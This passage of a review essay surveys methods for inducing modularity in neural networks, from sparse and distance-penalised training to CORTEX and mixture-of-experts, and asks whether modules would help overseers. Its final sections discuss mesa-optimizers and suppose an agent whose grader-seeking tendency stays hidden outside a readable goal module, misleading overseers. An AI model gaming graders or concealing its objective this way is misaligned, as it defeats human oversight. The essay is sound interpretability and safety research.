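If this training makes networks easier to understand, it should also help automated tools. Nainani (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* by searching for circuits, small parts of a network responsible for one behaviour. The search compares two similar inputs, such as an 8, which has closed loops, and a 3, which does not. It copies the activity of one unit at a time from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3 and measures how far the output moves toward the output for the 8. The units with the largest effects form the circuit for detecting closed loops.

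Nainani trained one digit classifier with each of five methods and searched each one for a circuit that detected circles and another that detected straight lines. The output gap below measures how far a circuit's outputs were from the whole network's, so lower is better.

| Training method | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Search time, circles | Search time, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s |
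| Absolute weights | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s |
| Absolute weights, swapping | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s | 86.9 s |
| Distance-weighted | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s | 86.5 s |
| Distance-weighted, swapping | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s |

The full method ranked first in every column, and Nainani concludes that it significantly improves circuit discovery. But the plain penalty produced most of the reduction in the gap. For lines, the difference between the plain penalty and the full method was well within the margin of error. The search was only about 2% faster than in the network without a penalty.

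Comparing the two middle rows with and without swapping also gives a rough idea of the noise. With absolute weights, swapping should make no real difference to the network, yet the gap fell by 0.39 for circles and rose by 0.31 for lines. Nainani's error margins come from repeated samples of images, so they do not cover differences between training runs. A penalty may also shrink all of a network's outputs, which would reduce the gap even if the circuit were no better.

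The drawbacks were clearer than the benefits. Training with swaps needed about one and a half times as much memory and took much longer. Nainani also warns that compressing a network into fewer units might force each unit to represent several unrelated things, which would make the modules harder to interpret.

### Separate modules for each direction of movement

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) provides stronger evidence about function. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. One task was to reach a goal on a four-by-four grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. Another was the same game in three dimensions, and a third was to go to the correct one of two keys. The network received the positions of objects relative to itself and had two hidden layers of 32 units.

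They adapted brain-inspired modular training by taking logarithms:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

The distance $d_{ij}$ between units in neighbouring rows lies between 1 and about 1.41, and $d_s$ was 0.95. Subtracting $d_s$ from $d_{ij}$ makes the longest connections count about nine times as much as vertical ones, instead of 1.4 times. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is lower for one strong connection than for several weak ones with the same total weight. Leaving distance aside, two weights of size 1 add $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ to the penalty, while a single weight of size 2 adds $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

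As the penalty rose, the networks split into modules by direction of movement. One module used horizontal positions to choose between left and right, and another used vertical positions to choose between up and down. In the three-dimensional game, a third module handled forward and backward. Separate training runs gave similar divisions.

To check what the modules did, the researchers disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to $-50$. In the three-dimensional game, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. A network trained on the key task with a weaker penalty was less cleanly divided. Disabling one of its modules reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

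They also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module, which made the network move the wrong way instead of not moving. In the key task, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 when they disabled the module, and to 1 success for every 103 failures when they reversed its signs. These interventions show functional modularity directly, though setting parameters to $-50$ is crude. Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activity instead of weights may work better in complex networks.

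When modules emerged, the success rate fell by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle game and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8% in the key task. The structure of the tasks probably explains the difference. An obstacle is directly to the right only if it is one step away horizontally and at the same vertical position, so a module that receives only horizontal positions lacks the information to determine whether moving right is safe. Soligo and colleagues observed that as the penalty increased, the networks responded less to obstacles and more to the goal. In the key task, both modules needed the input that identified the target key, and both kept it at every penalty strength tested.

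The penalty can thus produce a clean division by discarding information needed for good decisions. The division was also easy to find in these tasks because the inputs and actions were already separated by direction.

In the computer game Pong, by contrast, the player moves along only one axis, so the task has no natural division, and the method produced a single sparse module. A network with 37 parameters could win every game. The network was sparse enough for the researchers to see that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, which would be a weakness against an opponent with a different strategy. They removed that input and retrained the network with only a minor loss of performance.

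### Recurrent networks with positions in space

In a recurrent network, any hidden unit can connect to any other, so layers do not limit where modules can form. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) placed 400 hidden units on a square grid and used brain-inspired modular training to teach the network the 20 cognitive tasks from Yang and colleagues (2019). About 100 units stayed important. The researchers grouped these by the tasks in which they were active, then compared their positions with 10,000 random rearrangements.

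Units with similar functions were close together far more often than chance would predict, but not in networks with a plain penalty or none. This difference was bound to appear, because a plain penalty does not depend on position and so does not favour placing similar units near each other. It does not show that the wiring of those networks was less modular.

*Growing Brains* also reports a better balance between accuracy and sparsity with the distance term than with a plain penalty for the 20 tasks when the units were on a square grid. When the researchers arranged the units in a line, or used a harder set of 84 tasks, the two penalties performed about equally well. The distance term therefore grouped similar units together without worsening this balance, but did not reliably improve it.

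Jascha Achterberg and colleagues developed a related method, spatially embedded recurrent networks, in 2023. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, describe its loss as

$$L = L_{task} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}\, D_{ij}\, C_{ij}|$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, $W_{ij}$ is a weight and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two units. The communicability $C_{ij}$ measures how easily signals spread between them along all possible routes, not just the direct one. The 2023 networks became modular, and many of their units responded to a mixture of variables. The second result is a reminder that modular wiring does not require each unit to have a single job.

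Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 such networks and 1,000 with a plain penalty, at gradually increasing penalty strengths. The 100 hidden units had fixed positions in a box. The task was to remember a goal and later choose the move that led closer to it. They also trained 100 networks of each kind to recognise spoken digits using spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do. In both tasks, the spatial networks reached a higher Q than the networks with a plain penalty.

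The spatial networks and the networks with a plain penalty also differed in their kind of modularity. The researchers measured the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections are much stronger than the rest. For example, a unit with four equal connections has an entropy of 2 bits, while one with 97% of its weight on one connection and 1% on each of three others has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. Among the spatial networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy, but networks with a plain penalty could be modular and still have high entropy.

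Sheeran and colleagues conclude that a spatial penalty restricts networks to a narrow range of modular designs. Entropy alone is weak evidence for this, because it depends on how unequal the weights are and not on which units they join. The correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight is more informative. In a spatial network, it was $-0.43$ halfway through training and $-0.28$ at the end. Short connections carried more of the weight, so the layout helped to determine where the modules formed.

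### Modularity and success at the task

None of this establishes that modules make recurrent networks perform better. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks on the same spoken digits, with 20 random seeds per setting. Signals took longer to travel between distant units, and gradient descent adjusted the units' positions as well as the weights. Modularity rose steadily with the strength of a distance-weighted penalty, but with a plain penalty it peaked at an intermediate strength. Accuracy fell as either penalty grew stronger.

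Some local structure appeared without any penalty. When the researchers deleted the longest 5 to 30% of connections, networks with learned positions lost less accuracy than networks that learned each delay separately. Their modularity also rose more than that of a random network after similar pruning. Long connections can thus be less important even when they are not penalized, though the modules became clear only after pruning.

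Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, report large gains in performance, but mostly from something other than a penalty on connections. They gave 312 units the positions of real nerve cells in a mouse's visual cortex. Some networks also started with weights based on which of those cells had been active together. The three tasks were a choice between two moves, a judgement about noisy motion and a decision whether to respond. The table shows the average accuracy over 20 runs for five of the eleven versions.

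| Penalty | Positions | Starting weights | Choice | Motion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | None | Random | 0.63 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Distance | Mouse | Random | 0.79 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Distance and communicability | Grid | Random | 0.62 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Distance and communicability | Mouse | Random | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Distance and communicability | Mouse | From mouse activity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

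Starting weights derived from mouse activity gave the largest and most consistent improvement. Shuffling them among the connections made little difference, so the improvement did not depend on the mouse's particular wiring. Real positions also helped, especially with random starting weights. However, every version that started from mouse activity also had a spatial penalty, so the experiment cannot show how well those weights would have worked alone.

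The newer study's baseline seems weak. Sheeran and colleagues trained networks, including some with a plain penalty, to more than 90% accuracy on a very similar choice task, also with ten passes through the training data. Part of the advantage in the newer study may therefore come from how badly its ordinary networks trained.

Its most relevant result is that the more modular of two versions was less accurate. Networks with random starting weights, mouse positions and both factors in the penalty reached a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5, but scored only 0.63 on the choice task. Another version, which started from mouse activity and used a communicability term that instead pulled the network's overall pattern of communication toward that of the mouse, was much less modular but scored 0.985 on the same task.

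### Which ingredients matter

Sparsity accounts for much of the modularity. Soligo and colleagues measured isolation, the share of a module's total connection strength that stays inside the module, and found it far higher with any version of the penalty than without one. Distance and swapping raised isolation further, but by less as the penalty grew. A strong enough penalty on any kind of connection leaves so few connections that separate pathways form even without distance or swapping.

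Distance matters more for whether a network's structure matches its function. Soligo and colleagues divided each network into modules twice, once by its weights and once by which units were active together. The two divisions agreed better when the penalty included distance, and this advantage grew as the penalty got stronger. Swapping did not improve the agreement. The better agreement is stronger evidence for an effect of distance than a higher Q is, because sparsity alone can raise Q.

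The balance between distance and weight also needs care. When the researchers removed the penalty on vertical connections by setting $d_s$ to 1, the networks kept many of them. The modules were highly isolated, but they matched the patterns of activity poorly.

Letting units move helps mainly when the inputs and outputs tie particular units to particular places. In Soligo and colleagues' layered networks, swapping the positions of units shortened important connections. The networks could then keep those connections, so they lost less performance at a given sparsity. Sheeran and colleagues obtained modules with units in fixed positions. Every hidden unit in their networks received all the inputs and contributed to all the outputs, so training could place a computation almost anywhere from the start.

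Mészáros and colleagues argue that if units could move freely and distance only added to the penalty, they would probably all move to the centre, where every connection is short and the penalty no longer favours one pattern of wiring over another. They avoided this by making distance useful, since their networks needed delays to process sound, and by applying the penalty only to the weights. Swapping also avoids it, because units only trade places within a fixed set of positions.

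The right penalty strength depends on the task. In the grid worlds, modules emerged when $\lambda$ was between about 0.02 and 0.04. Well above that range, the networks first responded only to the goal, and then their sparsity and success rate collapsed. In Pong, penalties up to 0.05 had almost no effect on performance, but above that some training runs deteriorated badly.

Timing matters because a strong penalty can remove connections before the network has learned which ones it needs. In the formula experiments, Liu, Gan and Tegmark used a weak penalty for the first quarter of training, a penalty ten times stronger for the next half, and the weak one again for the last quarter. Soligo and colleagues compared several schedules and got the best results when they raised the penalty from zero between 20% and 30% of the way through training. They later deleted the weakest connections and trained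 without a penalty, which recovered some performance. The modules stayed as isolated as before because the deleted connections could not return.

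## Encouraging modules in language models

Researchers have trained small language models under a severe connection cost, but nobody seems to have trained one with modularly varying goals. The nearest equivalents let different parts of a model learn from different kinds of text. All these methods require more computing, from about a fifth more time per training step to a thousand times as much computation.

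A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and nearly all current ones are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately.

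### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed the harshest connection cost, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code with a limit on the number of connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. This resembles the retina runs in which every connection cost the same regardless of length, except that the researchers set the number of connections directly. On a toy language task, they tried penalizing an approximation of this number instead, and predictions were slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

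To see how the models worked, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two answer choices, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activity. At the same overall prediction loss, the circuits in sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero.

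The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. A circuit for nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Both the model and dense models of similar ability made this error, and a successful prediction of this kind is better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit is.

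These circuits are easy to read, but they are not clearly modules. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its own task, but deleting a functional module should also leave other tasks intact, and some units in the more complex circuits served other tasks. A higher clustering score would not be enough to show that the circuits are modules either. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that pruning made networks trained on random data more clusterable, but no more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

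### How far to trust the circuits

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller.

Drori also found that searching for circuits can produce misleading ones. In a nonsense task, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this rule. A sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

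Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The examples used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it must have used the first person's gender. But many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in those cases, because they reversed the second person's gender.

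Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. Part of the problem may be that Drori set deleted units to zero instead of their average activity, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) separately supports sparse training. It examines single weights instead of whole circuits and finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

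### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given total size, fewer connections also mean worse predictions. Gao and colleagues improved predictions and made circuits smaller by enlarging the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. But they could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the computation and the limit on size as problems.

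For these reasons, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and then look for the same connection patterns in larger dense models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

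The researchers suggest using this method to study deception or goal-seeking, which are very different from punctuation. In a comment on Leo Gao's announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons.

Limiting activity instead of connections may be more efficient. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only the most active units of each feed-forward layer pass on a signal. Its neurons mostly respond to one concept each, and a moderate increase in width makes up for the loss of accuracy. Limiting activity in this way is closer to the energy penalties in the mathematical models than to a connection cost. In a post on the different kinds of sparsity, Gao defends sparse weights as a straightforward way to ensure that interactions between units are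 sparse too, but calls the inefficiency "terrible".

### Penalising weights between preset clusters

Other researchers reward separation directly. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues added a clusterability term to the loss of small image classifiers, and also tried initializing the weights in clusters. Both methods made the networks more clusterable with little drop in accuracy.

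Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the idea to language models. They divide the units on each side of a weight matrix into equal blocks before training, pair up the blocks, and measure the share of squared weight that stays inside a pair:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{CE} - \lambda C$$

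Here $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. Subtracting $\lambda C$ has the same effect as adding $\lambda(1 - C)$, a penalty on the share of squared weight that crosses between clusters. This penalty acts like a connection cost in which length is 0 inside a cluster and 1 between clusters. Connections inside a cluster are not penalized, so the network does not have to become sparse.

The blocks are arbitrary. That hardly matters in an untrained network, where the units of a layer are interchangeable. But the researchers applied the method to the feed-forward layers of two language models that had already finished training, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, whose units already had roles. Further training on Wikipedia text therefore had to rearrange existing computations to fit the blocks. It did so quickly in Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters:

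| Clusters | Expected by chance | Before | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The loss rewards $C$ directly, so these scores are evidence only that the penalty works. In the retina experiments, direct selection for Q also gave high scores but usually failed to separate left from right. Golechha and colleagues report that many layers of GPT-2 small could become highly clustered before performance suffered. But they measured performance by the loss on Wikipedia text, so they could have missed damage to other abilities.

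In an image classifier, the clusters did specialise. One cluster could recognise deer by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. On average, the circuit for a category had about 61% more parameters in a network trained without the penalty. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), the earlier paper, reported similar results for the same set of photographs. Golechha withdrew it in July 2025, some months after the longer study appeared.

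The evidence of specialisation in GPT-2 small is much weaker. Golechha and colleagues ran the model with only one of its four modules switched on at a time and counted how many of the four failed on each prediction. All four failed on about 30% of predictions in the ordinary model, but on only about 1% in the clustered one. They conclude that most predictions in the clustered model need only one or two modules. But often only one module failed, so each of the other three could make the prediction alone. That looks more like redundancy than specialisation, and an overseer who switched off one such module might change nothing.

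Golechha and colleagues hope that modular training will eventually give better control over harmful behaviour, but they have not tested this.

### Separate parameters for separate subjects

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, September 2026) works with much larger models and seems to improve their predictions. It starts with text labelled by domain: general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. It divides the model's weights into groups, such as the weights of one attention head, and creates one module for each domain plus a shared module. Each group belongs to all seven modules in different proportions, which add up to 1.

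The gradients determine the proportions. If several domains push a group's weights in similar directions, the group moves toward the shared module. If one domain has an unusually large gradient that conflicts with the others, the group moves toward that domain's module. The weights $W$ in a group then change by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \sum_k \pi_k\,(s_0 + s_k)\,G_k$$

where $G_k$ is the gradient from domain $k$, $\pi_k$ is that domain's share of the data, and $s_0$ and $s_k$ are the group's proportions in the shared module and in the module for domain $k$. Suppose a group is 85% in the code module, 10% in the shared module and 1% in each of the other five. Gradients from code then count at 95% of their normal strength, and gradients from law at 11%.

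Meng and colleagues used this method to continue training two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 8 and 32 billion parameters. They then removed each module and measured the loss on its own domain. The table gives averages over the six domains.

| Model | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, CORTEX | Loss, CORTEX without the domain's module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.868 | 1.730 | 1.886 |
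| Qwen3-32B | 1.608 | 1.479 | 1.644 |

Removing a module raised the loss on other domains by only about 0.01, so the modules specialised. The update rule alone accounts for some of this specialisation. Removing a module also raised the loss most on its own domain when the proportions were random and never changed, but the effect was a quarter to a sixth as large.

The last column suggests that the modules only partly separate the model's knowledge. Without its law module, for example, a model should still be roughly as good at legal text as one with ordinary training. Removing a module takes away an advantage that CORTEX added, but most of what the model knows about the domain remains in the rest of the model. The method would therefore be a poor way to delete dangerous knowledge.

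CORTEX increased the time per training step by 18 to 24% and needed about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much memory. It adds no overhead when running the finished model. It requires meaningful labels, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the modules may be less accurate when domains overlap.

CORTEX differs from modularly varying goals in two ways. Every training step includes text from all six domains, so the goal never changes and ease of rewiring gives no advantage. The modules also correspond to whole domains instead of subgoals. A smaller test with a 160-million-parameter model illustrates the second difference. Its six tasks included looking up a number from three letters, adding two numbers, looking up two numbers and adding them, and reversing the letters before looking them up. Modularly varying goals should favour one lookup module that serves all three lookup tasks. CORTEX doesn't allow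 a module that only some tasks use, so lookup has to go into the shared module or develop separately for each task.

These tasks would suit a real test of changing goals. A researcher could keep lookup, addition and reversal as subgoals, combine them in a new way every few thousand steps, and check whether each subgoal developed its own module. A natural extension would be to sample goals randomly, as the AI Safety Camp team proposed.

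### Experts that specialise without labels

Mixture-of-experts models divide the work without domain labels. They replace a feed-forward layer with several networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If it becomes slightly better at one kind of token, the router tends to send it more of that kind, and its advantage grows. The same happened with the gated weight matrices of Sandbrink and colleagues.

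The router can also send most tokens to a few experts, so developers often add a loss term that encourages it to spread tokens evenly across all of them. This term does not require the experts to differ in any way that a person would recognise.

Golechha and colleagues describe MONET, a model whose experts learn during training to handle different types of input, without anyone assigning tasks to them. The comparisons in the CORTEX study provide less evidence about specialisation, since Meng and colleagues report lesion tests only for CORTEX and its random version. They also trained a version of Qwen3-32B with six experts per layer, which reached an average loss of 1.531, better than ordinary training but worse than CORTEX. The extra experts gave it many more parameters, which may explain the improvement over ordinary training.

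Even if experts specialise strongly by domain, the model might not have one module per domain. Each layer has its own router, so legal text could go to the second expert in one layer and the fifth in the next. Training experts also resembles training with modularly varying goals only loosely. The experts process different data, but the whole model is trained on one goal, and the router selects experts for each token without any rewiring.

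### Why results from small networks may not carry over

In the retina networks, a pixel could affect the output only through a few units in successive layers, so removing the crossing links was enough to separate the two halves. Transformers are harder to divide because every layer can read what all earlier layers have added to the residual stream. In a model with 12 attention layers and 12 feed-forward layers, the first layer can send signals directly to the other 23. Two groups of units can therefore influence each other without any direct connection. Golechha and colleagues clustered only the feed-forward layers of their language models, so the attention layers could still mix information from different clusters. The channels of the residual stream also have no natural positions, so a distance-weighted penalty like the one Liu and colleagues tested on simple tasks would need an invented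 layout.

Ordinary training text also gives a language model more variety than a retina network gets, because it covers thousands of subjects. If variety alone produced clear modules, ordinary language models should already have them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives some evidence of order in such models. It found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with the neurons of its feed-forward layers as with the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to pick out concepts. Sparse circuits are not necessarily modules, but this finding raises the standard that any special training method has to beat.

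Unlike a missing connection in an evolved brain, a zero in a weight matrix usually saves nothing on a graphics chip. These chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the chip processes the whole matrix, it performs about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. Skipping the zeros means using slower parts of the chip. Gao and colleagues report that the matrix units of Nvidia's H100 chip perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

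Some chips can run faster when the zeros follow a regular pattern, with at least two in every four weights, but the speed-up is at most twofold in theory, and Gao and colleagues generally measured less. They argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match the density of ordinary chips, because it would need room for wires between arbitrary points. Mixture-of-experts models largely avoid the problem, since the weights within each expert are dense and the chip can skip whole experts.

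Finally, a slight drop in accuracy hardly matters in a small experiment, but a company that sells a language model would have to make up for it with more computation or offer a worse product than its competitors. Experts and CORTEX are easier to justify because they can improve predictions, whereas sparse weights and preset clusters have to make the model easier to understand or control by enough to justify any loss of capability.

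## Whether induced modules fall where overseers need them

Modules make a model easier to oversee only if they separate things that matter for safety. A language model could have one module for French and another for chemistry, and an overseer could study both without learning whether the model pursues a goal of its own. An oversight-relevant boundary is a division within a model, such as one between its objective and its knowledge of the world, that a human could use to oversee it.

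### Learned optimizers

The boundary around an objective matters most for a learned optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and the algorithm that trains it the base optimizer. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that give a low loss, but the networks it produces need not be optimizers. An image classifier, for example, generally maps pictures to labels without searching. When training produces an optimizer, the safety properties of the training algorithm may not carry over to it.

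One reason for overseers to look for an agent's objective inside the agent is that it can differ from the objective used in training. Suppose an agent learns to leave rooms in which the exit is always green. Its objective could be to reach exits or to reach green things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. A test reveals the difference only if someone thinks to try a grey exit. An overseer who could find and read the objective would not have to guess the right test.

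Two other boundaries would be useful. If planning were separate from perception, an overseer could monitor the planner, or disable it without losing the system's ability to recognise images. If a dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens, were separate from ordinary biology, a developer could remove it or reserve it for vetted users.

### The case for a separate goal module

The AI Safety Camp team hoped that the pressures for modularity could make an agent hold its goals in a separate submodule. They imagined training a reinforcement learner in a small two-dimensional world where the objective changes during training but always requires the same navigation skills. They thought a connection cost might help, and they also considered the reverse design, with a fixed goal and changing requirements for reaching it.

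They also sketched a use for such a module, in which developers would find an agent's goals while it was still weak and understandable, freeze those parameters, and then let the rest of the agent become more capable. They highly doubted that this would work. One problem is that a goal module gets its meaning from the parts it connects to. A frozen weight that makes the agent favour signal 7 will still do so even if further training changes what that signal stands for from "diamond" to "anything shiny".

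We have better reason to expect a goal module to form in the first place. In the work on changing goals, modules tended to follow whatever varied independently. The logic circuits kept the XORs, which both goals needed, separate from the final step, which changed. In the energy-cost theory of Dorrell and colleagues, different units encode two variables if all combinations of the variables' extreme values occur. Both results suggest that if every objective occurs in every kind of room, the network should represent the objective separately from its knowledge of rooms.

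The mathematics of planning points the same way. A planning agent in state $s$ can score an action $a$ by

$$\text{score}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward the objective gives for reaching it. $V(s')$ is the best total reward the agent can expect from there on, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. $P$ depends only on the world, while $V$ depends on the world and the objective, but an agent can compute $V$ from $P$ and $R$ by searching ahead.

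For example, suppose the goal in a corridor of nine squares moves from the right end to the left end. An agent that searches ahead has to change two entries in its list of rewards, one for each end. An agent that has stored the best move for each square has to replace "right" with "left" in all seven squares between the ends. Frequent changes of goal therefore favour the agent with a separate list of rewards.

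Modularly varying goals also favour agents that search, so training that makes an objective easier to find could make a learned optimizer more likely to form.

### A test with a small agent

A suitable test could use randomly generated rooms of eight by eight squares, each room containing walls and six kinds of object. The agent sees the whole room, moves one square at a time and collects whatever it touches. An objective gives each kind of object a value of $-1$, 0 or 1. There are $3^6 = 729$ objectives, and 665 of them make at least one kind of object worth collecting.

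The objective would change every few thousand episodes and never repeat. The agent would not receive the objective as an input, so it could adapt only by learning from the rewards. Researchers would train the agent on 600 objectives and keep 65 for testing. The rules of movement, the appearance of the objects and the way rooms are generated would stay fixed.

One control group would train on a single objective throughout. In another, the rules of movement would change with every new objective, so agents would have no stable knowledge of the world to separate from the objective. To also test a connection cost, the researchers would need to compare agents with equal numbers of connections, because sparsity alone can speed up adaptation.

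To find a candidate module, they would retrain the finished agent on a few familiar objectives and select the smallest group of units that accounts for most of the change in the weights. They would keep this selection fixed for three tests. The main alternative to a goal module is that the agent stores a complete policy, or set of moves, for each objective and switches between these policies.

| Test | Result with a goal module | Result with stored policies |
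|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the module on a new objective | Nearly the same score as after retraining the whole agent | A much lower score, because no stored policy fits |
| Copy in the module saved under an earlier objective | The agent collects what it collected then | The same, if the module is the switch |
| Make some floor tiles slippery, retrain everything except the module, then copy in the earlier module | The agent pursues the earlier objective and copes with the tiles | The agent slips, because the earlier policy does not allow for the tiles |

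Success would require the results in the middle column for all three tests, in most training runs and in rooms the agent had never seen. A high Q alone would not be enough. A random group of the same number of units should fail the tests. The test with slippery tiles is the most demanding, because new knowledge of the world has to work with an old objective. It also tests, on a small scale, the plan to freeze the goals while the rest of the agent improves.

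### Why the boundary could fall elsewhere

A connection cost divides a network where few signals need to cross, which may not be where the meaning changes. In the test agent, these places might coincide, because the planner needs only six values from the objective. In a language model, an objective might refer to thousands of concepts, and the links between the objective and the model's knowledge could be among the densest in the network. The grid-world agents of Soligo and colleagues divided into modules by direction of movement, so every module helped pursue the goal.

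Modules do not always follow even an easy boundary. A connection cost separated the left pixels from the right in only 56% of the retina networks, although very little information needs to pass between the two halves. In the matrix model, some wrong pairings of inputs and outputs have no higher cost than the right one.

Varying the objective has a different weakness, because it can expose only the part that varies. In a learned optimizer, the part that stays constant may be the dangerous one. Suppose an automatic grader scores an agent on a long series of different tasks. A goal module might hold the current task, while a tendency to seek high marks from the grader, which is useful in every task, stays mixed with everything else. An overseer who read the module would find a harmless task and could wrongly conclude that it was the agent's whole objective.

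Training on a known set of objectives may also tune the network to that set. The test partly guards against this by including 65 unfamiliar objectives, but they have the same form as the other 600. An agent could handle all of them by adjusting six values and still need widespread rewiring for a different kind of objective, such as visiting certain squares in a particular order.

Planning might not have a single location either. One search could run across several modules, or each module could contain its own. In the modular-addition network, each of the three modules worked on the whole problem, and the network needed all three. A model with separate modules for different subjects could have one planner for writing code and another for persuading people, and an overseer who found the first might miss the second. The parts that plan may also be directions in the units' joint activity, like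 the parts found in some of the networks that learned cognitive tasks. In that case, no group of units would contain the planner.

### When the score becomes the target

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training directly for a high modularity score, but the score may then lose its meaning. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and blocks negative ones, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 doesn't change the network's outputs.

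Suppose a layer has two outgoing weights of size 1, from different units. One stays inside a cluster and the other crosses to another cluster, so the share of squared weight inside clusters is 0.5. Rescaling the unit with the crossing connection reduces that weight to $1/3$, and the share becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{9}} = 0.9$$

The score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, yet the network computes the same function and just as much information crosses between the clusters. There is no evidence that training has raised the score this way, but a training loss that rewards the score does not prevent it.

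In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) say that the clusterability training of Golechha and colleagues made circuits smaller but did not increase task specialisation. This seems too harsh for the image classifier, where some clusters did specialise, but it fits the weak evidence from GPT-2 small.

Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding specialised groups of neurons as a screening tool, and caution that it isn't designed to identify a group's subtask or the relationships between groups. An overseer could use it to decide where to look, but would still have to work out whether a group held an objective, a piece of knowledge or something else.

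### How few links specialisation requires

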